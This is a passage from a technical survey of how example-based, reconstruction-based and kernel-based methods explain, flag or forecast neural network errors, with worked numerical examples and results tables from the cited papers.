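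Even with a fixed corpus, several sets of weights may work equally well. Suppose we add a fourth example at (2, 0). SimplEx could still rebuild (1, 1) with the original weights, but it could also use 0.25 of (0, 0), 0.25 of (0, 4) and 0.5 of (2, 0), with nothing from (4, 0). If (4, 0) is a misclassified patient, only the first explanation contains a warning.

Crabbé and colleagues prove that the weights are unique if no corpus representation is a combination of the others with coefficients that add up to one. A corpus can meet this condition only if it has at most one more example than the layer has units. The limit for their 50-unit layers is 51, but they used corpora of 100 to 1,000 examples, so the proof doesn't apply. Running SimplEx again wouldn't reveal whether other weights fit equally well, because it always starts from equal weights and would probably find the same blend.

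Redundant examples also make an explanation less useful to the reader. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) addresses this with a different kind of reconstruction. It scores a small selection of training examples by how well their loss gradients combine to rebuild the gradient of a new example. A loss gradient shows how each weight in the model should change to reduce the loss. A training document that mostly repeats another adds little to the reconstruction, however influential it is. The score can therefore favour a varied selection over several near-copies of the most influential document.

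Even a perfect reconstruction shows only that the network's output for the input is the same blend of its outputs for the corpus examples, including any errors in them. The network can still be wrong, so SimplEx has the same weakness as nearest neighbours when a network relies on a shortcut, such as a hospital's marker on an X-ray.

A network can be right about an input even when the residual is large. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) looked for outliers among a classifier's latent representations and found that some data from outside the training distribution were still "in-task", meaning the model could handle them. The paper also searched for a geometric property of the latent space that would identify such data, but has not found one yet.

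No method is likely to remove these limits entirely. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites a proof that no detector can learn to recognise every kind of unfamiliar input perfectly from familiar data alone. It also points out that an input can seem more or less probable depending on the space in which one measures it, such as the pixels or a hidden layer. The residual also depends on the space, because a different layer would give a different hull.

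### Comparing how the network uses features

SimplEx accounts for which hidden units are active but not how much each contributes to the prediction. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) introduced PCX, which uses these contributions. PCX treats each unit as a concept, such as "feather" or "water", and estimates how much that concept contributed to each prediction. It then clusters each class's training images by these contributions. The centre of each cluster is a prototype, which here means a typical way the network recognises the class, rather than an image patch as in ProtoPNet.

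A new prediction is suspicious if its contributions are unlikely under every cluster for the predicted class. PCX also shows which concepts make the prediction unusual. For one photograph of a flamingo, the network relied more than usual on the water and less than usual on the colour red. Treating each unit as a single concept is a simplification, because many units carry mixtures of features.

Contributions worked better than activity when Dreyer and colleagues tested whether the clusters for some animals could detect images of related animals from other classes. Across three networks, the AUC was 0.71, 0.79 and 0.83 with contributions, and 0.56, 0.61 and 0.60 with average activity. SimplEx might therefore give better warnings if it rebuilt contributions instead of activity, but Dreyer and colleagues didn't reconstruct either in these tests.

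Dreyer and colleagues also compared PCX with standard methods for detecting images from unrelated collections. The table shows the AUC, averaged over three networks and four collections. CUB-200 contains photographs of 200 bird species. The ImageNet test covered only 50 of the 1,000 classes.

| Basis of the warning | CUB-200 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax share | 0.920 | 0.855 | 0.959 |
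| Energy, a score that combines all the logits | 0.874 | 0.895 | 0.996 |
| Distance to class averages, adjusted for spread | 0.808 | 0.647 | 0.843 |
| Distance to the nearest PCX prototype | 0.971 | 0.809 | 0.988 |
| Likelihood under the PCX clusters | 0.980 | 0.872 | 0.991 |

PCX was the best method on the bird photographs, while Energy was slightly better on the other two datasets. Energy's low average on the birds is mostly due to one network. On the other two networks, it averaged 0.957, compared with 0.985 for PCX. The main reason to choose PCX is therefore that it can explain its warnings, and sometimes its failures to warn.

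In one such failure, an ImageNet network labelled a blurry image from another collection "Windsor tie", and PCX accepted the prediction as normal because the network was behaving as it usually did. The concepts in the explanation still revealed a shortcut. Many training images of ties had a low resolution, so the network had learned to treat blur as evidence of a tie, and blur contributed strongly both to this prediction and to one of the prototypes for the class.

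PCX has an advantage over SimplEx for forecasting because people can inspect its prototypes before any new data arrive. The main prototype for "carton", for example, relied on a watermark that appeared on many of the training images. An engineer who saw this could forecast that adding the watermark to other pictures would make the network more likely to label them "carton", and then test the forecast. The prototypes also revealed errors in the training data, such as tigers labelled "tiger cat".

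This requires someone to look at the images for each concept and recognise what they have in common. The clusters also become unreliable when a class has few training images, so PCX may work worst for rare classes, where a warning is often most useful.

### Explaining the warning itself

PCX produces its own warnings, but many systems already have a separate OOD detector, a program that flags unfamiliar inputs. *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) uses reconstruction to explain why such a detector flags one image and accepts another. The method reduces a hidden layer's representation to scores for a limited number of concepts, rebuilds the representation from those scores, and passes the result through the rest of the network. If the detector still works as well as before, the concepts capture the information it needs.

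Detection completeness is the share of the detector's advantage over guessing that remains after the reconstruction. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.50, so if the AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.88, the advantage falls from 0.40 to 0.38. The detection completeness is then 0.38/0.40, or 95%. Classification completeness is a similar measure for the network's accuracy.

Choi and colleagues tested five detectors on a network that recognised 50 kinds of animal with 92% accuracy, using photographs of places as the unfamiliar images. They first learned concepts with an earlier method that uses only the network's classifications. These concepts preserved 98% to 99% of the network's advantage in accuracy, but only 67% to 77% of the detectors' advantage. When the researchers also trained the concepts to reproduce the detectors' scores and to separate accepted images from flagged ones, the concepts preserved 94%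 to 97% of the detectors' advantage and still preserved 98% to 99% of the network's.

A reconstruction can therefore preserve a network's answers and still lose much of the information that shows an input is unfamiliar. With SimplEx too, the part of the representation that it fails to rebuild may have little effect on the output but still be an important sign that the input is unfamiliar. A user who sees only the blended examples and not this residual would miss that sign.

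A drawback of the improved concepts is that learning them requires a set of unfamiliar images. Choi and colleagues used a general collection of photographs for this and tested the concepts on other collections. It remains uncertain how well the concepts would explain warnings about very different data, such as images from a faulty camera.

The concepts also helped explain individual errors. The network had labelled a picture from the collection of places "collie", and one detector accepted it. The picture scored as high as a normal photograph of a collie on a concept that the researchers describe as "furry dog skin". It did show a dog's fur, but the test counted the acceptance as an error because the picture came from the collection of places.

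## What does rebuilding the input reveal?

SimplEx and PCX work with a network's internal representations. Researchers also rebuild the input itself, for three purposes. They turn a hidden layer back into an image to see what the network has kept, treat a badly rebuilt input as a warning, and build classifiers that pick the class whose model rebuilds the input best. Decoding a hidden layer examines the network that made the prediction. The warning usually doesn't use that network, and the classifier replaces it.

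### Turning a hidden layer back into an image

Inversion by optimisation starts from an arbitrary input, such as random noise. Gradient descent then adjusts the input, with the weights fixed, until the layer's representation matches that of the original. The alternative is to train a second network, called a decoder, on many pairs of representations and inputs. The decoder can then turn any representation into an input in a single pass.

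The two methods give different results when many inputs share a representation. The two-unit network that compares numbers represents (7, 4) and every other pair whose first number is 3 more than its second as (3, 0). Optimisation that starts at (20, 10) ends at (16.5, 13.5), because it lowers the first number and raises the second by the same amount until they differ by 3. A decoder that minimises the squared error returns the average of the training inputs with that representation. If these are (7, 4), (9, 6) and (20, 17), it returns (12, 9). For images, such an average looks blurred.

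A blurred reconstruction may mean that the layer has lost the detail or that the decoder is poor. Schneider and Vlachos (2020), in *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, introduced ClaDec to separate these causes. They freeze the classifier and train a decoder to rebuild the input from one of its layers. For comparison, they train an autoencoder, a network that encodes an input as a list of numbers and then decodes it. It has the same design as ClaDec, but its encoder and decoder both learn to rebuild the input. The classifier has probably discarded any detail that is missing only from ClaDec's reconstruction. If the autoencoder's reconstruction lacks the detail too, the design or the data may be the cause.

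ClaDec was tested on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. New classifiers were also trained on the reconstructions alone.

| Layer decoded | Error, ClaDec | Error, autoencoder | Accuracy of new classifier, ClaDec images | Accuracy of new classifier, autoencoder images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth from last | 1.93 | 1.87 | 87.8% | 87.5% |
| Third from last | 4.56 | 3.63 | 87.7% | 86.3% |
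| Last | 28.6 | 8.48 | 89% | 83% |

ClaDec's images were less like the originals but more useful for recognising the clothes. This is unsurprising at the last layer, whose ten numbers are the class scores, but there was also a smaller effect of the same kind at the third layer from the end.

The images can help with diagnosis. For one misclassified sandal, the reconstruction from the third layer from the end looked like a sneaker, without the dark openings in the shoe. The openings were still visible in the autoencoder's version and in the reconstruction of a correctly classified sandal. An engineer would learn roughly where the network lost the openings, but not which training examples caused this. In a user study in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022), Schneider and Vlachos found that even non-experts could identify features that a classifier had kept or discarded.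 But a feature that survives in one layer may not affect the answer, because later layers may not use it.

### How much each layer loses

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much information about its input each layer loses. They studied nine ImageNet classifiers built from convolutional layers, which apply the same weights to each small patch of their input. For each layer, they fitted a linear decoder to rebuild the patches from the layer's output and scored it by R², which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

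In seven of the nine networks, the score fell from about 1.0 in the first layer that combines neighbouring positions to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last such layer. In the other two networks, the last such layers scored 0.66 and 0.79.

The best predictor of the score was compression. This is the number of independent directions in which the patches vary, relative to the number of values the layer outputs. Four layers of ResNet50 had the same shape but scored 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. The layer that scored 0.85 compressed its input by a factor of 3.5, and the others by factors of 6.8 to 7.6.

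Training made little difference. When Spiridonov and colleagues replaced a layer's weights with random ones, the average score changed by about 0.1 at most, and in 10 of 13 networks it rose slightly. Much of the information loss therefore comes from the layer's shape and the data reaching it. This supports ClaDec's use of a comparison network with the same shape, because a decoded image alone can't show whether the network learned to ignore a detail or the layer was too narrow to keep it. Larger decoders also recovered more from the layers that compressed most, so a detail missing from a reconstruction may still be in the layer.

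In *Opening the Black Box*, Thurn, Jefferson and Erdmenger (2024) trained small decoders on untrained networks. If information about the input disappeared before the last layer, they could predict that training the network would fail. This saves computing time, but it doesn't predict how a successfully trained network will handle new data.

### Different images, same representation

A network that turns 150,528 pixel values into 1,000 scores must give the same scores to many different inputs. This is harmless if those inputs all show the same object, but Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that they often show different objects.

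The researchers built an ImageNet classifier that can be run backwards to recover its input exactly. Its final representation has as many numbers as the input image, but only 1,000 of them are logits, and the rest have no effect on the answer. The researchers combined the logits of one photograph with the remaining numbers of another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the logits of the first. The classifier's error rate was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet18, a standard classifier. Gradient descent produced similar images for ResNet152, an ordinary network, although the logits matched only approximately.

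These images are the reverse of the usual adversarial examples, because they change what a person sees without changing the network's answer. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained to resist the small changes used in the usual examples were more vulnerable to these images than undefended classifiers.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which does little to make a network learn the shape of a digit if something simpler already predicts the label. To test this, they added a clue to MNIST's handwritten digits, either a single pixel whose position indicated the label or a background texture that matched the digit. At test time they removed the pixel or shuffled the textures. They also tried a new loss, which penalises the network if a second classifier can work out the label from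 the numbers that the network doesn't use for its own prediction.

| Clue | Error, ResNet | Error, reversible network | Error, reversible network with new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 73.8% | 57.1% | 34.7% |
| Background texture | 87.8% | 73.7% | 60.0% |

All the networks had made almost no errors on the training data. The new loss helped, but an error rate of 35% after removing one pixel is still very poor for digits that anyone can read.

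In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested whether people recognise the inputs that a network treats as equivalent. Starting from noise, they used inversion by optimisation to make "model metamers", images whose activations at a chosen layer matched those of a photograph. People then sorted these images into 16 categories, where guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

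People found metamers from the late layers of all ten image networks much harder to recognise than the original photographs, and for metamers from the last layers they did little better than guess. Many of the metamers looked like noise. The networks recognised them as reliably as the originals, as intended. Two networks that recognised spoken words gave similar results.

Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people couldn't recognise, so part of what a network treats as equivalent is peculiar to that network and not required by the task. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this, as it produced recognisable images from late layers by matching several networks at once. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a different search method and found images that were further from the original than metamers but that other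 networks recognised more easily. Noise-like images are therefore only some of the inputs that a late layer represents in nearly the same way. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that, of the training changes Feather and colleagues tried, adversarial training helped most but didn't close the gap between networks and people.

These experiments explain why later layers can't correct some errors. Once two inputs have the same representation, no later layer can tell them apart, and neither can nearest neighbours or SimplEx. But researchers constructed these inputs deliberately, so the results don't show how many ordinary errors have this cause or how well a network will do on future photographs.

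### Reconstruction error as a warning

An autoencoder can also monitor the inputs to another system. Engineers train it only on normal data, usually with a narrow layer in the middle so that it can't copy its input. They assume it will rebuild normal inputs well and unusual ones badly, so they flag any input with a large reconstruction error.

A small linear example shows how this can fail. Suppose the normal data are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). An autoencoder with one hidden number can store the average of a point's two coordinates and output it twice, which rebuilds all three points perfectly. It turns (2, 3) into (2.5, 2.5), with a mean squared error of 0.25, but rebuilds (1000, 1000) with no error, so the distant point looks more normal than the slightly noisy one. A weighted average of the three known points, which is how SimplEx blends representations, could get no closer to (1000, 1000)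 than (3, 3), about 1,410 away.

Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that a fully trained linear autoencoder rebuilds some points perfectly at any distance from the data. ReLU autoencoders can do the same because they are linear beyond their last bend. Autoencoders with sigmoid units do better far from the data because those units level off, but they can still rebuild points between two groups of normal examples too well.

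Bouman and Heskes trained an image autoencoder with two hidden numbers on the digits 4, 5 and 7. They then decoded many pairs of hidden numbers into images and measured how well the autoencoder rebuilt each one. One image resembled none of the three digits but had an error of 0.014, whereas the best-rebuilt training image had an error of 8.47. When they used the digits 0 and 1, a mixture of the two had an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the training images.

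Only some networks had these faults, depending on the random seed and the choice of digits. The faults could vanish after one pass through the training data and return after the next. One well-rebuilt image turned out to be an unusually slanted 1, not a fault. The search shows that the faults exist but doesn't measure how often a real input would fall into one. Bouman and Heskes recommend running a similar search before relying on an autoencoder, using gradient descent instead of a grid when there are many hidden numbers. They also point to training methods that limit how well the network can rebuild inputs unlike the normal data.

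### Why an unfamiliar image can seem more normal

Generative models learn to produce new data like their training data, and many can calculate a likelihood, a measure of how probable an input is under the model. A high likelihood does not always mean that an input resembles the training data. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) describes models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs that gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to their training images. The models seemed to have learned low-level statistics, such as how neighbouring pixels vary, more than what the photographs showed.

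High likelihood can be misleading even if the model is perfect. Suppose 3,072 numbers, as many as in a CIFAR-10 image, are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The list with the highest likelihood is all zeros, but nobody would ever see it, because a random list's distance from all zeros (the square root of its summed squares) is nearly always close to √3072, or about 55.4.

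One remedy is to flag any list with an unusual length. This catches the zeros, but it misses a list whose first number is 55.4 and whose others are all zero, because its length is right. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty* (Osada, Takahashi and colleagues, 2022) combines the length test with reconstruction. It uses a normalising flow, a generative model that turns an image into such a list and can run backwards to rebuild the image. The rebuilt image should match the original exactly, but computers round numbers, and the rounding errors tend to grow on unfamiliar images. The method measures the resulting error in the rebuilt image and deliberately increases it when the list has an unusual length.

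The table shows the average AUC for separating familiar images from other collections, noise and adversarial examples.

| Basis of the warning | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder error | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Unusual length | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Normalising flow error | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Normalising flow error, enlarged for unusual length | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The autoencoder was worse than guessing on TinyImageNet. After training on CIFAR-10, it had an AUC of 0.08 for photographs of towers, so it ranked a tower as more normal than a CIFAR-10 photograph 92% of the time. The combined method had no comparable weakness in these tests. However, the attacks targeted a classifier, not the detector, and Osada and colleagues acknowledge that an attack designed for their method might get past it.

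Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, have a related problem. A natural test for unfamiliar images is to add noise to an input, let the model remove it and measure the remaining error. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) prove in *DUO* that, with an ideal model, the average error differs between familiar and unfamiliar images for two reasons. Some kinds of image are easier to clean than others, even when each is cleaned by a model made for it. Using a model made for the wrong kind also adds an error, which is never negative.

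Suppose the ideal model for photographs leaves an average error of 10 on photographs, and the ideal model for house numbers leaves an average error of 3 on house numbers. If using the photograph model to clean house numbers adds 4 to their error, the total is 7. That is still below 10, so house numbers look more normal than photographs, even though the model is wrong for them.

Javid and colleagues' method, DUO, also measures how strongly the model's internal features respond to a slight change in the noisy input. It needs no examples of unfamiliar data, because it uses rotated and flipped familiar images instead to choose which layer to measure. It improved the average AUC by about 0.06 over the strongest earlier methods and ran more than 30 times faster than the best of them on the main benchmark.

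The simple test does work on some data. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) reports that the error after a single cleaning step matched or beat several established methods on three collections of tabular data. Users therefore need to test a reconstruction warning on the kinds of unfamiliar data they expect, including data simpler than the training set.

As with SimplEx's residual, a warning that an input is unfamiliar doesn't mean the prediction is wrong, and familiar inputs can still cause errors. A separate autoencoder can show which parts of an input it failed to rebuild, but it has no information about the classifier, so it can't show whether those parts affected the prediction. It therefore does little to help diagnose errors, and it can't predict the classifier's answers on new data.

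### Choosing the class that rebuilds the input best

An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from the input. A generative classifier learns what the inputs of each class look like, then chooses the class that best accounts for a new input. To classify an image with a diffusion model, we add noise to the image and use the model to predict that noise once for each possible label. If the average error is 0.21 with the label "waterbird" and 0.24 with "landbird", the method chooses "waterbird" because its error is lower. Diffusion models can misjudge images of house numbers as normal because noise is easy to remove from them, but this matters less here because the method compares errors on the same image.

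Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that generative classifiers are less likely to rely on shortcuts. If most waterbirds in the training data appear in front of water, an ordinary classifier can lower its loss by recognising water, and learning about the birds then lowers it only a little further. A generative classifier has to model the bird as well as the background.

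The tests used five standard datasets. For three, the score is accuracy on the group where the model does worst, such as blond men in a dataset where nearly all blond people are women. The fourth tests the model on tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data. The fifth uses satellite images from a later period, and the score is accuracy in the region where the model does worst. The table compares ordinary training with the best of three methods designed to counter shortcuts. None of the methods used information about which examples contained the shortcut.

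| Task | Ordinary training | Best counter-shortcut method | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| Blond or not | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Tumour in tissue from a new hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Land use in satellite images | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| Toxic comments | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier ranked first on every task, though only narrowly on hair. On familiar data, it was also more accurate than ordinary training for the birds, tissue and satellite images. It was slightly less accurate for hair. For toxic comments, its accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for ordinary training, which is a large loss for a gain of 8 percentage points in the worst group.

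The large gain on birds partly depends on the network that compressed the images for the diffusion model, which had already been trained on other data. When Li and colleagues replaced this network with a simple method fitted only to the bird images, accuracy in the worst group fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, still nearly twice the figure for ordinary training. The same replacement improved the result on tissue from 90.8% to 93.8%.

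Model size doesn't seem to explain the generative classifiers' advantage. Larger ordinary classifiers did no better on the birds, and in one comparison on toxic comments, both types of model had the same size and design. Training the ordinary classifier to predict both the text and the label left its accuracy in the worst group at about 35%, while the generative classifier reached 61%. The benefit came from learning what the text looks like given the label.

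Generative classifiers can still learn shortcuts. In experiments with artificial data, Li and colleagues found that these classifiers tend to rely on the features that vary least within a class. When the genuine feature was consistent, a simple generative classifier made almost no use of a shortcut that was right 90% of the time. When the researchers made the genuine feature four times more variable, the generative classifier did worse than an ordinary one on both familiar and shifted data. A hospital marker that looks the same in every X-ray could therefore mislead a generative classifier too, particularly if the signs of disease vary from patient to patient.

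The amount of computation required is a serious obstacle. Each diffusion model had 395 million weights, compared with 26 million in ResNet-50, and took about three days to train on one graphics processor. To classify one image into two classes, it processed 100 noisy copies with each label, or 200 passes through the network where an ordinary classifier needs one. Li and colleagues call this much computation impractical. Their text classifier requires much less because it needs only one pass per class.

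A generative classifier can also help engineers diagnose and predict failures, because it can generate examples of each class. As one model trained on the hair task, the image it generated from a fixed sample of noise gradually became a blond man, which suggested that the model had weakened the link between hair colour and sex. If a model generated every waterbird in front of water, an engineer could predict trouble with waterbirds on land and test for it. The absence of such a pattern would be weaker evidence, since a model can use a feature that doesn't appear in the images it generates. The hair model also reached 90% accuracy on hair colour while its images still had obvious flaws.

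## Can a prediction be written as a sum over the training examples?

Nearest neighbours and SimplEx choose their examples by comparing representations in a trained network. Training offers a more direct link between a prediction and the data. Each update changes the weights by an amount that depends on particular training examples, so in principle we can write the final output as a sum of contributions from the training examples. Researchers have derived several such sums, and some are exact. But an exact sum exists for wrong predictions as well as right ones, which limits what it can explain.

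### Kernel machines

A kernel machine is a model that stores training examples and answers by comparing each new input with them. Its output is

f(x) = b + a1·K(x, x1) + a2·K(x, x2) + … + an·K(x, xn)

The kernel K scores how similar the input x is to each stored example. Training sets the weights a1 to an and the constant b, which stay fixed afterwards.

For single numbers, a common kernel is e raised to the power −(x − xi)². If the stored examples are at 1 and 2, an input of 1.5 has a similarity of 0.78 to each, and an input of 10 has a similarity of almost zero to both. The terms of the sum show which examples produced the answer. If all the similarities are close to zero, the user also knows that the model has no similar examples on which to base a prediction.

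Deep networks have largely replaced kernel machines because they are usually more accurate. If a deep network were equivalent to a kernel machine, its predictions could also be explained as sums over the training examples.

### The last layer

For a linear last layer, a result called the representer theorem provides such a sum. Suppose we hold the earlier layers fixed, so that each input x has a fixed latent representation h(x), and train only the weights w that produce one class's logit. The logit is the dot product w·h(x), which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Training minimises the total loss plus a penalty of (λ/2)·|w|², a form of weight decay whose strength is λ. At the minimum, the pull of the examples on the weights exactly balances the penalty's pull towards zero:

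λ·w = e1·h(x1) + e2·h(x2) + … + en·h(xn)

Here ei is the remaining error on example i. In a softmax classifier, it is 1 − p if the example belongs to the class and −p if it doesn't, where p is the predicted probability of the class for that example. Dividing by λ and taking the dot product with h(x) turns the logit into a sum over the training examples. Each example's term is its weight, ei/λ, times a kernel, which is the dot product of its latent representation and that of x.

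A training photograph of a cat that gets a 99% share for "cat" has a weight of 0.01/λ in the "cat" logit, while one that gets 60% has a weight of 0.4/λ, which is 40 times as much. The sum therefore gives more weight to examples that the network still fits poorly, including mislabelled ones, which can help with diagnosis. The sum holds only at the exact minimum, so an engineer who stopped training early would have to train the last layer further. Like a neighbour vote, it explains only the last step of the prediction.

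### Following the whole of training

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, removed the restriction to the last layer by following all the weights through training. The derivation uses the gradient ∇f(x), a list of how fast the output for x changes as each weight increases. It assumes gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps.

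1. The weights move in the direction that lowers the total loss fastest.
2. The total loss is a sum over the training examples, so this movement is also a sum, e1·∇f(x1) + … + en·∇f(xn). Each ei is the rate at which the loss on example i would fall if its output rose. For a loss of half the squared error, this is simply the correct answer minus the current output.
3. As the weights move, the output for any other input x changes too. Its rate of change is the dot product of ∇f(x) with the movement, which is the sum of ei·∇f(x)·∇f(xi) over the examples.
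4. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives the final output:

final f(x) = initial f(x) + the sum over all examples of ∫ ei·Kt(x, xi) dt

Here Kt(x, xi), called the tangent kernel, is the dot product ∇f(x)·∇f(xi) at time t. Its total over training is the path kernel. Two inputs are similar in this sense if the same changes to the weights would move both outputs in the same direction. In the two-unit network that compares numbers, an update on (7, 4) left the answer for (4, 7) unchanged because the two inputs activate different units, which makes their tangent kernel zero.

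The kernel from the representer theorem is one part of this larger kernel. Courtois, Morel and Arias point out in *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) that the gradient with respect to the weights of a linear last layer is the latent representation itself. The remaining parts of the kernel come from the earlier layers.

### An exact sum for a wrong answer

Suppose we pour x litres of water into an empty two-litre jug and want to predict how much stays in it. The correct answer is min(x, 2), because anything over two litres spills. The model is f(x) = wx, with w starting at 0, and the training examples are (1, 1) and (2, 2). Setting w = 1 fits both examples perfectly, so training ends there.

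The gradient of wx with respect to w is x, so the similarity of two inputs is their product throughout training. The errors on the two examples are (1 − w) and 2(1 − w). Under gradient flow with half the squared error as the loss, w grows at a rate of 5(1 − w), so these errors add up to 0.2 and 0.4 over training. The first example therefore contributes 0.2 × 1 × x to a prediction, and the second contributes 0.4 × 2 × x.

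| Litres poured | From (1, 1) | From (2, 2) | Prediction | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 |

The sum is exact for both predictions, and the examples have the same shares in each, 20% and 80%. The shares therefore can't be used to tell the correct prediction from the one that is wrong by eight litres. The 80% share also doesn't mean that the prediction depends on (2, 2), because training on (1, 1) alone would have led to w = 1 too.

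The similarity scores are no better as a warning that an input is far from the data. The similarity to the second example is 3 for 1.5 litres and 20 for 10 litres, so the input farther from the data gets the higher score. Dividing each score by the lengths of the two gradients, a common correction, gives exactly 1 for every positive input.

Domingos concludes from the theorem that a network's weights are effectively its training examples stored on top of one another, and that the path kernel is the right measure for finding examples similar to an input. In his view, the theorem would also explain why networks become unreliable as inputs move away from the nearest training example, since kernel methods do the same when inputs have many dimensions.

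That last argument works only if similarity falls with distance, and the jug shows that it can rise. Domingos also notes that distant points can have similar gradients, as the peaks of a sine wave do. So knowing that such a sum exists isn't enough to forecast how a network will behave far from its data. We would also need to know how its kernel behaves there.

### Is it really a kernel machine?

Domingos's version of the formula looks more like a kernel machine than the one above does. Domingos divides each example's contribution by the path kernel and calls the result the example's weight. Courtois and colleagues object that this weight depends on the new input, which makes it hard to interpret. Domingos acknowledges this but considers the weights' role similar enough to that of the weights in a kernel machine.

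For example, suppose the error on a training example is 1 in the first half of training and 0 in the second, with each half lasting one unit of time. Input A has a gradient similarity of 2 to this example in the first half and 0 in the second, and input B has the reverse. The path kernel is 2 for both inputs, but the example contributes 2 to the prediction for A and nothing to the prediction for B, so its weight is 1 for A and 0 for B. In an ordinary kernel machine, an example would contribute equally to the predictions for two inputs that are equally similar to it. Here its contribution also depends on when in training the gradients are similar, which the path kernel doesn't record.

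Courtois and colleagues suggest stopping the derivation one step earlier and leaving the errors inside the integral. The network's rate of change at each moment is then exactly a kernel machine, and the finished network is the accumulated result of many different kernel machines. Its prediction can still be written as a sum over the training examples, but not with one fixed set of weights and one kernel.

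### Finite steps and practical optimisers

Domingos's formula is only approximate for real training, which takes finite steps. Suppose a model's output is w² and one step moves w from 1 to 2. The output rises by 3, but the slope at the start of the step is 2, which gives a rise of only 2. The average slope along the step is 3, which gives the correct rise.

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) use this correction to make the sum exact in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*. For each training step, they take the training examples' gradients at the old weights, because those gradients determined the step, and average the new input's gradient along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. This gives one kernel machine for each step.

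For classifiers with the usual loss, they can combine these into a single kernel machine. If we treat the logarithm of each softmax share as the output, the loss on an example is minus the output for its correct class. The rate ei is then always 1 for that output, so the weights no longer vary with time or with the new input, which meets the objection about changing weights. The network must also start with the same output for every input, so they set the last layer's weights to zero at the start. However, all the information that distinguishes one example from another is now in the kernel, which still depends on every step of training.

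Bell and colleagues checked the formula on a small network that sorted points into three classes. When they averaged over 100 positions along each step, the sum matched the network's output to the precision of the computer. On MNIST, the match was poor with one position per step, which corresponds to the earlier approximate formula, and close with 200.

Computing the sum requires a saved copy of the network from every training step and the gradient of every training example at each step. With 60,000 images and 1,000 steps, that would be 60 million gradients, each containing at least one number for every weight. The network produces the same output in a single pass, so the sum is useless as a shortcut for forecasting that output.

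The contributions were also hard to interpret as an explanation. In the three-class problem, they did not track the distance between points. Some examples near the boundaries between classes contributed slightly more than others in their class, probably because the network was still getting them wrong late in training. Bell and colleagues conclude that most contributions reflect a general change in the network's internal representation, to which many examples add a little. The contributions therefore don't give a user a short list of responsible examples.

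Most engineers also train on small random batches of data and use optimisers more complex than plain gradient descent. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) derives sums for four common methods. With momentum, which carries part of each update over into later ones, an example's past errors still contribute, but their effect fades exponentially. RMSprop and Adam rescale each weight's updates by the recent size of its gradients, so weights whose gradients fluctuate strongly contribute less to the similarity.

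These sums give the expected output over random orders of the data, not the output of one particular network. They leave a remainder that shrinks with the step size, more slowly for Adam than for the other optimizers. The proofs require smooth activation functions, so they don't fully cover ReLU networks.

### Outside the training data

Based on the theorem, Courtois and colleagues expected good predictions near the training data and poor ones far from it. To test this, they trained a network to fill in the inside of a connected shape given its outline. A simple rule can solve the task by tracking, along each row of the image, whether the number of outline points so far is odd or even.

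After training on 10,000 images, the network scored 99.80%. The score is the area shared by the network's answer and the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover. The network also filled several confusing new shapes perfectly, but it scored only 51% on a still more complicated shape, so it had not learned a general rule. These results don't show that the kernel explains the failure. The kernel was too computationally demanding to calculate for this network, and the paper's version of the theorem doesn't cover the optimiser used.

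A one-dimensional version of the task is more informative. The input was a row of 128 zeros and ones, and the network had to output, at each position, whether the number of ones so far was odd. Courtois and colleagues designed a network that could follow this rule exactly, using the same pair of ReLU units that computes an absolute difference in the two-unit network. A width of 2 was enough in principle, but training found the solution only at widths of 8 or more, unless the weights started very close to it.

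When training succeeded, the network extrapolated. Trained on rows with 10 ones, it had an error of about 0.0000001 on rows with 20. Small changes to the architecture prevented this. With several extra layers, the network learned only an approximation, and its error grew from about 0.0001 on rows with 4 ones to 0.001 on rows with 10 and 0.01 on rows with 20.

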